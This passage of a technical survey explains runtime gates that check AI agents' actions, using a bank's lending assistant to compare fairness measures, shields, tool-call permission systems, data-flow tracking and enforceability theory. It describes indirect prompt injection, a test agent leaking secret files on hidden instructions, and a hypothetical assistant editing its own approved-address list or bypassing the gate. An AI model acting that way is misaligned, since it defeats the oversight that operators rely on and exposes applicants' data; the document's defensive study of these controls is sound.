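| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 4 |

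The bank treats the groups equally by two measures. In each group, it refuses 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of its refusals are correct. But it wrongly refuses 20% of reliable applicants in group A and only 5% in group B. It could equalise those rates while catching the same share of defaulters by refusing 16 reliable applicants in group B instead of 4, but then only half of its refusals in group B would be correct.

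Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let *d* be the share of a group that would default, *c* the share of defaulters refused and *v* the share of refusals that are correct. Then:

*r* = *d*/(1 − *d*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *d* differs, *r* must differ too, unless every refusal is correct or the bank catches no defaulters. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result, that three fairness conditions for risk scores can all hold only if the groups have equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

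Despite these results, the bank can still enforce one measure or keep the differences on several within a tolerance, but it has to choose. Its existing rule, that two applications differing only in ethnicity must get the same decision, does not remove the need to choose, because a model that ignores ethnicity could pass it and still produce the table above. The bank would also have trouble checking a limit on *r*, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

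### Who should write the rule?

Whoever chooses a fairness measure, or decides how long a robot must respect a refusal, settles a question that people reasonably disagree about. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have the right to make such decisions. Developers of language models have faced the same question. Anthropic researchers adopted "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria partly because the criteria were simple and memorable, and seemed to capture most of what the researchers wanted from an aligned AI. *Desired behaviors*, an analysis of ethics in machine learning, criticises this justification as circular.

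One reply is that developers make these choices even if they write no rules. If the bank trains a model only to predict defaults, the model still produces some pattern of wrongful refusals. With a written rule, outsiders can at least see what the bank chose and dispute it. Wider participation can also help. The designers of the home robot worked out its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, whereas only academics reviewed the rehabilitation robot's rules.

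The main reply is that formal rules should set a minimum and leave the rest to people. Even *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into logic for automated reasoning, calls an ethical review of the entire system essential. At the bank, a gate could enforce the approved addresses and the daily limit without much controversy. Staff could review letters that might be degrading, and the board could choose a fairness measure, publish its reasons and hear appeals.

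This division of labour seems sensible, but it doesn't settle all of the disagreement. People may dispute the minimum, and someone has to decide which letters are doubtful enough to need a human reader. If the bank sets that threshold too low, its staff will have more letters than they can read carefully, but if it sets it too high, applicants will receive degrading letters that no one at the bank has seen.

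## How does a runtime check stop or change an AI system's action?

Most gates follow the same basic procedure. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give a detailed version for FORGE, their gate for language-model agents. In general form it has five steps:

1. Intercept the proposed action before it has any outside effect.
2. Collect the facts that the rules need about the action, the system or person behind it, and what happened earlier.
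3. Evaluate the rules against those facts.
4. Allow the action, block it, replace it or refer it to a person.
5. Record the proposal, the facts and the decision.

The fourth step needs a convention for cases where rules disagree or none applies. In FORGE, one rule that denies an action overrides any number that allow it, and if no rule applies, the gate uses the operator's chosen default. A bank that blocks by default has to list everything its assistant may do, and the gate will block any legitimate action missing from the list, whereas allowing by default requires the bank to foresee every kind of harm.

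Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, an early runtime check for military robots, blocked actions by default, which suits actions that can't be undone. But it relied on accurate sensor data. If the robot's sensors mistook a civilian for a combatant, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still let the robot shoot the civilian.

### The loop at the bank

The lending assistant may approve no more than 50,000 euros a day without human sign-off. To enforce this, the gate keeps a running total *T* of the day's approvals without sign-off. When the assistant proposes a loan of *a* euros, the gate allows it if *T* + *a* ≤ 50,000 and otherwise refers it to an employee. Suppose the total has reached 44,500 euros by mid-afternoon:

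| Proposed loan | *T* before | *T* + *a* | Decision | *T* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 44,500 | 49,500 | Allow | 49,500 |
| 3,000 | 49,500 | 52,500 | Refer; an employee signs off | 49,500 |
| 400 | 49,500 | 49,900 | Allow | 49,900 |

The loan of 3,000 euros leaves the total unchanged because the rule counts only approvals without sign-off. If the loans of 5,000 and 3,000 euros had arrived together, the gate could have approved both, because each fitted under the limit on its own, and the total would have reached 52,500 euros. The gate therefore has to check loans one after another, or reserve each amount before it releases the money.

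The assistant is also allowed to send applicant data only to approved addresses. Suppose it proposes to email an applicant's payslips to her employer's payroll office to confirm her salary. The gate checks every recipient, including anyone copied in, finds that the payroll office is not on the approved list, and blocks the email. It could instead replace the email with one to the bank's verification desk, or ask an employee.

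This rule seems simpler because it needs no running total, but it applies only to applicant data. The assistant may still ask the payroll office about opening hours, for example. The gate therefore has to detect whether a message contains applicant data, even if the assistant has paraphrased a payslip. Gates differ considerably in how they establish such facts.

### Shields for learning systems

A system trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Checking only its next action can come too late, as it did when Pac-Man was already trapped between two ghosts. A shield avoids this by working out in advance which situations still leave a safe way to continue.

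In an invented example, a water tank holds 10 litres and must not overflow. Once the controller opens the inlet valve, the valve must stay open for three minutes, and the level rises by one or two litres a minute. At 8 litres, a check that looked only one minute ahead would let the controller open the valve, because the level could reach at most 10. But three minutes of inflow could bring it to 14. A shield would permit opening the valve only at 4 litres or below, since 4 + 3 × 2 = 10.

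*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that keeps the system within the rule whatever the environment does. A program can find these states by elimination. It starts with *W*₀, the set of all states that do not themselves break the rule, and repeatedly removes states that offer no safe action:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = the states in *W*ᵢ where at least one action is certain to lead to another state in *W*ᵢ

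Once there are no more states to remove, the shield permits only actions guaranteed to lead to a remaining state. For the tank, a state must include both the water level and how long the valve has been open.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. At the bank, a preemptive shield would offer the assistant only approved addresses, and a post-posed one would let it enter any address but replace an unapproved one. The preemptive version needs a learner that can work with a changing list of options. The post-posed version can be added to a finished system, but its designer has to decide which action to substitute.

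Both versions depend on a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent must cross slippery ground to reach a goal without sliding into lava. The tool uses the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the user sets a threshold for the shield. The tool computes the shield once, before training.

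That is possible because the grid world is a program whose rules are known exactly. Nobody has a comparable model of loan applicants, or of the people who answer a bank's emails. *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith) instead uses monitors that predict violations and intervene before they happen. These monitors reduced violation rates in language-model agents, but their predictions can be wrong, so the approach lacks the guarantee that an accurate environment model would provide.

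### Holding approval rates within a bound

A difference in approval rates between two groups can't be seen in any single loan decision, so the gate in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a whole sequence of decisions. It overrides a decision-making model when necessary to keep a measure of group fairness within a bound, and it is designed to intervene as little as possible.

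Suppose the bank wants its approval rates for groups A and B to differ by no more than 10 percentage points at the end of each month. With one applicant left, it has approved 26 of 50 applicants in group A (52%) and 4 of 9 in group B (44%). The last applicant belongs to group B, and the model recommends refusal. A refusal would lower group B's rate to 40%, 12 points below group A's, so the shield approves the loan, which raises group B's rate to 50%.

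Waiting until the last applicant may be expensive, since an override earlier in the month might have gone to someone the model considered almost good enough. The shield can plan for this by working backwards from the end of the month. Let *n* stand for the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group so far, and *V*(*n*) for the lowest expected cost of finishing within the bound:

*V*(*n*) = the average, over possible next applicants, of the smaller of [cost of approving + *V*(*n* after approving)] and [cost of refusing + *V*(*n* after refusing)]

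Each decision carries a penalty only if the shield overrides the model's recommendation. At the end of the month, *V* is zero if the rates are within the bound and infinite otherwise, so the shield never chooses a path that must end outside the bound.

In tests on well-known datasets, the shielded models stayed within the bound in every run over a single period. Over repeated periods they stayed within it in most runs but not all, because the guarantee fails if members of one group appear too rarely. The loss in accuracy or profit was usually small, though it grew as the bound became tighter. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the method as suitable for systems already in use, so the bank would not need to retrain its credit model.

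It would, however, have to give up its rule that the assistant must give the same decision to two applications that differ only in ethnicity. If the groups in the example are ethnic groups, the last applicant received a loan because she belonged to group B. The shield would not have changed the refusal for an identical applicant from group A. Before installing the shield, the bank has to choose between equal treatment of individuals and similar approval rates across groups.

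### Rules for tool calls

Gates for language-model agents usually check tool calls. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a *trigger*, the event that activates it; a *check*, one or more conditions that must all be true; and an *enforcement*, the response. In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The lending assistant's daily limit fits the same form:

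- Trigger: the assistant is about to approve a loan.
- Check: the loan would take the day's total without sign-off above 50,000 euros.
- Enforcement: ask an employee.

AgentSpec can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the language model which rule it is about to break and let it plan again. The last option relies on the model that proposed the violation to correct it.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec in three settings. It intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent and prevented every traffic violation in eight driving scenarios. A simulated household robot carried out some dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories without AgentSpec and none with it. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

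These results show that the language can express useful rules, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Even the handwritten rules could make people inspect code needlessly. In one category, they flagged 24 programs for inspection, and the researchers judged all 24 harmless.

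Agents that read outside material are particularly vulnerable to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For instance, a payslip uploaded to the bank might contain hidden instructions to forward other applicants' files. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage by giving the agent only the permissions it needs for its current task.

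A Progent permission names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. To handle one application, the assistant might have permission to read that file, request the applicant's credit record and email the applicant. The gate applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can end the task, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

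A language model writes the initial permissions from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Since hidden instructions could also deceive this model, a *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old permissions *P* with the proposed ones *P*′. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

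so that the new permissions allow nothing the old ones did not. Anything broader needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

The bank could use this mechanism to enforce its daily limit of 50,000 euros. Once the day's approved loans total 44,500 euros, the assistant would have permission to approve a loan of up to 5,500. After it approves one for 5,000, the bank's software would reduce the permission to 500, which needs no authorisation because it narrows the permission. Restoring the limit to 50,000 the next morning would widen the permission, so someone would have to authorise the daily reset.

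Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of email, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden instructions planted in the data. For this test, Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every request for broader permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check could not have stopped anything. Most of the protection came from the language model's initial permissions, which reduced successful attacks to 2.5% without any later updates. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can write sensible permissions, but it provides little evidence about what the approval step adds.

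Progent checks an agent's tool calls but not its written replies. It also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies by hand, which is easy to get wrong.

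### Following data from one step to the next

Suppose the bank divides the work between two agents. One reads the credit file and summarises it, and the other uses the summary to write an email. The second agent never opened the file, so a check on its own tool calls would not find that the email contains applicant data.

FORGE handles this by recording events such as messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links showing which earlier events might have influenced each one. Its rules can follow these links through any number of steps and from one agent to another. Palumbo and colleagues write them in Datalog, a logical language from database research. In words, a rule against leaks has two parts:

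- An event carries secret data if it is a sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries secret data.
- Block an action if it sends something outside, carries secret data and depends on an untrusted input.

The first part refers to itself, so the label passes from the credit file to the summary and then to the email. The bank would drop the condition about untrusted input, because its rule forbids sending applicant data to unapproved addresses no matter what prompted the assistant to send it.

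The graph records possible influence because nobody can say exactly which parts of a conversation affected a model's next message. FORGE treats the message as depending on everything in the conversation so far. After the assistant reads one credit file, every later email in that conversation is treated as carrying the file's contents, even an email that only asks about opening hours. This avoids missed violations but causes more false blocks.

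In tests on AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy borrowed from another system reduced task completion to 33.2%. Gates can also improve task completion. In simulated airline customer service, average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse. The average rose because an agent that had been about to break the airline's rules often found a correct way to finish.

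*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks the commands that AI agents run in a computer's terminal. The text of a command may not reveal its effects, since running a short script can read dozens of files and contact a website. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, monitors its calls to the operating system, and holds back its network requests. It makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests only if the policy permits them.

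Tether also keeps a label on every file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then tries to upload the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory changed the report's label from "public" to "sensitive".

Its policy engine is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that under their test policy secret data never reaches an agent that started without any. The proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A separate component translates a program's activity into those actions, and the team could only test it. An attacking language model found gaps in early versions and succeeded in 40% of its attempts. After the team fixed the gaps, the attacker's success rate fell to zero.

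Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its main evaluation and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. The evaluation included only runs whose actions Tether could trace, and the researchers had refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. A company writing a new policy would probably see more mistakes at first.

### Verified code and unverified inputs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, also use formal proofs, but apply them to the code for an individual rule. A language model turns a request such as "do not email outsiders" into a short program and a set of conditions the program must meet. A verifier then tries to prove

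{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

meaning that if the conditions *C*pre hold before program *p* runs, the conditions *C*post will hold afterwards. For the bank's daily limit, the verifier could prove that the program always denies a loan without sign-off if the new total would exceed 50,000 euros.

The program still needs the loan amount. In VeriGuard's experiments, a language model extracted such values from the agent's text at runtime. If the text contained "5.000 €", the usual German way to write five thousand euros, and the model read it as five euros, the program would correctly apply the rule to the wrong number. The loan could then exceed the limit even though the proof remained valid.

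The bank can avoid this error by taking the amount directly from the payment system's field. The bank has no field that records whether a letter is misleading, so a verified program for that rule would still depend on a language-model judge. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a language model also drafts the conditions for the proof, so a user has to check that the conditions express what they meant.

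### After the gate refuses

How a gate responds to a violation affects both safety and usefulness. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses on a benchmark of attacks against agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
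| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Asking the agent for a new plan was not enough to ensure safety because it could still take the forbidden action. Stopping the call prevented that, and the explanation helped the agent finish its legitimate task. The gate should likewise return a reason when it blocks the lending assistant's email to the payroll office, or the assistant may keep trying similar addresses.

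Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that "allow" and "deny" are too few outcomes for business use, and proposes six others: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. At the bank, the gate could defer a loan until the next day's limit applies, or narrow the assistant's permissions by removing its email access after it reads a suspicious document. Rolling back works only for some actions. The bank can cancel a loan it has not yet paid out, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an applicant's salary to a stranger.

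### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

The easiest way to impose a rule on a language model is to write it in the model's instructions. In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues told an agent not to leak confidential data, then gave it a document with hidden instructions to leak it. The agent sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. When FORGE, a separate program, checked the agent's emails, no data leaked in any trial. The hidden instructions could influence the model's choices but could not alter FORGE.

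This is why the agent should not be able to change the gate's code, the rules, the list of approved addresses, the running total or the log. If the lending assistant could edit the address list, it could add the payroll office and then send an email that complied with the rules. It might do this without intending harm, simply because the list was an obstacle to finishing its task. The bank should therefore give the right to change these records to employees whose accounts the assistant cannot use.

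The agent must also have no way to reach the outside world except through the gate. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the gate intercepts every relevant action and that its facts are accurate, which applies part of Anderson's 1972 standard for reference monitors to agents. The guarantee does not cover a program that opens a network connection without using the software FORGE monitors. One general remedy is for the gate to hold the password or key for an outside service and add it only to requests it has approved. The service will then reject requests that bypass the gate.

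The operator also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. Tallam recommends that no action proceed without explicit approval, so the agent stops if the gate crashes. At the bank, this would delay loans and letters, but letting actions proceed would leave the assistant unchecked, possibly without anyone noticing.

### What companies have put into use

Commercial products rely on simpler methods than most of these designs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026:

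| Method | Systems using it |
|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as permitted folders or websites | 16 |
| Approval of individual actions by the user | 15 |
| Policies written by the user | 14 |
| Labels showing which data to trust | 0 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's intent | 0 |

The written policies were mostly instructions in ordinary language, which the agent's own model has to interpret and follow. If the bank put its rule on approved addresses only in such a file, it would have no gate for that rule.

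Wang, Li and Tian conclude from these figures that human participation is a more reliable foundation than automatic judgement. That could explain the figures, but companies may also prefer approval prompts because they are easy to build and leave responsibility with the user. Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge that a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts, and that users who tire of reading them click "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions with nothing to narrow them later.

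Both zeros in the table may understate actual use. The survey counted trust labels only if users could see and set them, so it may have missed products that track data internally. As for automatic review, Sistla and colleagues report that many production systems now have a second language model review an agent's commands before they run, so the gate depends on that model's judgment.

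## Which rules can a runtime check guarantee?

A gate can stop the lending assistant from emailing a stranger, but it can't make the assistant write a letter. Whether a gate can guarantee a rule depends on the rule's logical form, the events the gate controls and the facts available to it. Most of the theory comes from computer security, but it applies equally to rules based on ethical principles.

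### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* is a rule for which every violation is visible at a definite point in a trace and cannot be undone by later events. The bank's daily limit is one example. If the assistant has approved 48,000 euros without sign-off that day and then approves another 5,000, it breaks the rule at that moment, whatever it does afterwards.

A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, so no finite trace can violate it. One example is the rule that an explanation must follow every refusal. Even if an applicant has waited a month for an explanation, the assistant could still send it tomorrow.

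Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define both types by how a trace can continue. A prefix of a trace is its beginning, up to some step. Let *P* be the set of traces that comply with a rule:

- The rule is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite prefix with no continuation in *P*.
- The rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has a continuation in *P*.

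These definitions allow traces to go on forever, because a service like the lending assistant has no planned last step.

The many rules that are neither safety nor liveness properties all combine one of each. For example, in "answer every application, and never approve one without a credit record", the first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. The bank can split such a rule and have the gate enforce the safety part.

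### Monitors that can only stop a program

In 2000, Schneider proved that monitors whose only response is to halt a program can enforce only safety properties. His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must classify each trace on its own.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt the program even if later steps might have repaired the violation, because the program could end at any point. An enforceable rule therefore cannot let a non-compliant trace become compliant again.
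3. The monitor has to reject a bad trace after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show up within a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block everything else the seller tries to do until the seller provides the service, but it can't make the seller act. Similarly, a gate could block all the lending assistant's other work until the assistant has explained its latest refusal. If the assistant then stopped working, the applicant would still have no explanation.

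That gate would also block legitimate work, such as starting on the next application. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter safety property always enforces the original, but may rule out acceptable behaviour. A gate is *sound* if it lets no violation through, and *transparent* if it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged. At the extreme, a gate that blocks every email is sound, because it never leaks applicant data, but not transparent. The difficult question is which rules allow a gate to be both.

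### Holding actions back

In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can do more than halt the program. They modelled these monitors as *edit automata*, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of their own. This lets a monitor hold an action back and release it later, while the program continues as if the action had already happened.

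This is enough to enforce the bank's rule on explanations. When the assistant refuses a loan, the gate holds the refusal until the assistant writes the explanation, then sends both. If the assistant never writes the explanation, the gate never sends the refusal, so the assistant does not break the rule. The applicant then gets no answer, but this rule does not forbid that.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An endless trace complies with such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. The monitor can therefore hold actions until the trace complies, release them, and start again. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all.

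Overlapping tasks can defeat the method. Suppose the assistant refuses Anna, refuses Ben, explains Anna's refusal, refuses Carla, explains Ben's, and so on forever. Every refusal eventually gets an explanation, but at least one is always unexplained. A gate that had to preserve the original order would hold everything back indefinitely. Ligatti and colleagues found the same problem with a rule that a program must eventually close every file or other resource it opens. The bank can avoid the problem by holding each applicant's refusal separately, if letters to different people can go out in any order.

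Some actions cannot wait because the program needs their results to continue. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then show the program a reply, because the reply has to come from someone who received the email. The bank's gate cannot hold back a request for a credit record, which the assistant needs to decide on the loan. It can hold back a refusal, because the assistant can write the explanation without anything from the applicant.

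### Events that a gate can only observe

Adding a 24-hour deadline to the bank's rule on explanations would make it a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible and permanent. But a gate that can only block actions still couldn't enforce the rule because, as Schneider explains, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time. If the deadline were a number of program steps instead, halting the program would prevent a violation, but the applicant would still get no explanation.

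This kind of enforcement therefore works only for safety properties, and not for all of them. Basin and his colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating *controllable* actions, which a monitor can prevent, from events that are only *observable*. A gate can enforce a rule only if it can prevent every violation by blocking a controllable action. In the bank's case, the gate can block a refusal, but once the assistant has sent one, the deadline for explaining it can pass without any further action for the gate to block. The gate could prevent this by blocking every refusal, but it would then also block those that the assistant was going to explain on time.

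Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, divide events further according to whether the monitor can also perform them itself. Applied to the bank, their scheme gives four types:

| | Gate can prevent it | Gate cannot prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate can perform it** | Sending a standard letter | Delaying a reply |
| **Gate cannot perform it** | Sending a letter that only the language model can write | The passing of time |

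If the gate can send a standard letter, it can enforce the deadline by sending one itself shortly before the 24 hours are over. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, designed monitors of this kind for the small computers that run pumps and other industrial equipment. The monitors suppress incorrect commands from a controller infected with malware and issue correct ones when the controller fails to. Enforcement is harder at the bank because a standard letter doesn't explain a refusal unless the gate has the reasons for it.

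Inputs raise a similar problem. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* that a system's environment determines its inputs. A gate can close an input channel or supply a default value, but it can't control what people send. For example, an applicant might attach someone else's medical file. The gate can't enforce a rule that the bank must never receive such files, but it can enforce a rule that the assistant must never see them, if it can recognise them.

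### Rules that compare several runs

Schneider first excludes rules that no single trace can satisfy or break on its own. His example is *information flow*, which restricts what people can infer about secret data from a system's behaviour. Suppose the bank's website shows "please wait" after someone applies. Whether this reveals anything about the applicant's debts depends on what the website would have shown if the debts had been different, which a monitor that sees only one run cannot observe.

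Michael Clarkson and Schneider later called such requirements *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so it can restrict how traces relate to each other. The bank's rule on ethnicity is a hyperproperty because a refusal breaks it only if the assistant would have approved the same application from someone of another ethnicity.

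The gate can check this by doing the second run itself. Before releasing a decision, it copies the application, changes the recorded ethnicity, runs the credit model on the copy and compares the two results. If the bank records six ethnic groups, a full check needs five extra runs.

Both runs must start from the same state and use the same random choices in the model. The second run must have no outside effects, such as requesting another credit record or writing to the applicant. If the decisions differ, the gate has found a violation but cannot determine which decision is right, so it should refer the case to an employee.

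An easier option is to enforce a stricter rule that concerns only one run. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce this kind of rule. The bank could bar the credit model from receiving the applicant's ethnicity, so that two applications differing only in that field would give the model identical inputs. Neither approach deals with names or postcodes that indicate ethnicity, because the original rule covers only applications that are otherwise the same.

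### When nobody can undo an action

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?*, a July 2026 preprint, examines gates that can allow, block or replace a language-model agent's action before it takes effect, but cannot postpone or retract it. An agent's payments and emails often take effect immediately, so a gate may be unable to delay them. Ray first assumes that the gate has exact facts, such as whether a message contains personal data.

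Under this assumption, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish finite traces that still comply from those that have broken the rule.

The result covers every rule that at least one trace can satisfy.

These conditions are sufficient because the gate tracks the trace so far and blocks any action that would complete a violation. No violation gets through, and the gate never blocks an action in a compliant trace.

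The rule on explanations shows why a transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose the assistant refuses a loan and then works on other applications forever without explaining the refusal. At every step, the trace so far could also be the beginning of a compliant trace in which the explanation comes next. The gate must allow every action in that compliant trace, and the two traces are identical up to this point, so it allows every action in the non-compliant trace too.

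Ray shows that this would still hold if the gate made random choices or replaced actions. Replacing the refusal would alter a trace that might have been compliant.

This result differs from the one on edit automata only because they rest on different assumptions about whether an action can wait. Ray discusses a similar rule, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must immediately allow or block an irreversible payment. The system's designer can often change whether an action can wait.

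The condition on memory is easier to meet. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit by keeping a running total, but not by storing only the last loan. Ray's model of memory includes a separate counter for each recipient, date or other key. With one counter per date, the bank's gate does not need to reset the total at midnight, though it needs a trusted clock to supply the date.

Ray credits the underlying theory to earlier work on enforcement and adapts it to agents with irreversible actions and unlimited data. The preprint also covers gates that depend on error-prone judges, but this guarantee does not hold for those gates.

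### Can a rule ever apply?

A gate can correctly enforce a rule that no action could ever break. Suppose the bank limits individual loans to 10,000 euros, and an employee writes a rule to block the first loan of the day if it takes the daily total above 50,000. The rule looks like a safeguard but will never block anything. A program that detected such mistakes before deployment would be useful.

Ray's second main result is that no program can determine, for every rule in a sufficiently rich language, whether the rule can be broken. A language is rich enough if it has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. A machine with two such counters, known as a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Ray translates each machine into a rule that the system breaks exactly when the machine halts. A program that could always determine whether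 a rule can be broken could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

The gate can still enforce such a rule, because it only has to update the counters and check the next action. The result rules out a method that always gives the correct answer, but some individual rules may still be analyzable.

For a more restricted language, such a method does exist. Its main restrictions are:

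- Counters can only increase.
- Rules can compare a counter with a fixed number, but not with another counter.
- A rule about individual customers, recipients or dates can use only the counters for the one that the current action concerns.
- Different parts of a rule set cannot depend on each other's memory.

These restrictions reduce the analysis to a finite number of cases. Once a counter exceeds the largest number in any rule, its exact value no longer matters. If the bank's limit is 50,000 euros, the program can treat all larger totals as the same. The program also has to examine only one recipient or date at a time, because any recipient or date that can exceed its limit can do so without actions involving the others.

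The ban on comparing counters is essential. If one counter recorded additions and another subtractions, comparing them would be equivalent to having a single counter that could go up and down, and the original problem would return.

The restricted language can still express a spending limit for each recipient, a requirement to log in before opening a file, and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws access. Ray considers it sufficient for the common permission rules in Progent, the system that limits an agent to the tools it needs for its current task. At the bank, it would cover the daily limit. The analysis can take a long time in difficult cases, but its memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the rules.

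### The bank's five rules

These results sort the lending assistant's rules as follows:

| Rule | Type | Can a gate guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send applicant data only to approved addresses | Safety | Yes |
| 2. Approve no more than 50,000 euros a day without sign-off | Safety | Yes, with a running total and a trusted clock |
| 3. Follow every refusal with an explanation | Liveness | Not by blocking alone, but yes if refusal and explanation become one action |
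| 4. Same decision if only ethnicity differs | Hyperproperty | Only with a second run or a stricter rule |
| 5. Send no misleading or degrading letter | Safety | Only as reliably as a judge can identify such letters |

The gate may fail to recognise applicant data, so it can fully guarantee the first rule only if the bank applies the list to every email the assistant sends, including harmless questions to outsiders.

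For the third rule, the bank can replace the assistant's "refuse" action with "refuse and explain", which requires both a decision and a letter and sends either both or neither. The requirement becomes "never send a refusal without an explanation", which is a safety property. Ligatti and colleagues note more generally that a rule's type can depend on which actions a system has. In their example, users must eventually log in but never as the system's administrator. If the system has no action for logging in as administrator, only the liveness part remains.

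Combining the actions guarantees a letter, but it doesn't guarantee that the letter gives the real reasons. An assistant that wrote "your application did not meet our criteria" every time would pass a check for a non-empty explanation. Checking the content requires a judge, as the fifth rule does.

That fifth rule is a safety property because the assistant breaks it at the moment it sends a degrading letter. Its logical form therefore doesn't prevent a gate from enforcing it. But the gate relies on a judge, so it can guarantee only that no letter the judge has flagged goes out. That guarantee differs from the bank's rule whenever the judge is wrong.

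### What every guarantee assumes

Like FORGE's guarantee, all of these assume that every relevant action passes through the gate and that the system cannot alter the gate. Making a monitor more efficient can weaken these assumptions. Schneider describes monitors that save time by using a filter to forward only the steps that might matter. A program that corrupts the filter can bypass the monitor without altering the monitor itself.

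Lanotte and colleagues place their monitor on separate hardware with no internet or USB connection, and allow no one to reconfigure it while it is running. They argue that this does more than shift the security problem from the controller to the monitor, because the monitor does much less. Engineers may need to update the controller often, but the monitor enforces a property based on the physics of the plant, which seldom changes. A bank's rules change more often, so its gate needs a secure way to receive updates.

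The facts a check relies on must also be true. Lanotte and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor signals before they reach the controller. The bank's gate depends on an accurate clock, correct loan amounts and a current list of approved addresses. If someone uses an employee's stolen password to enter a false sign-off, the gate will apply the daily limit correctly and let the loan through.

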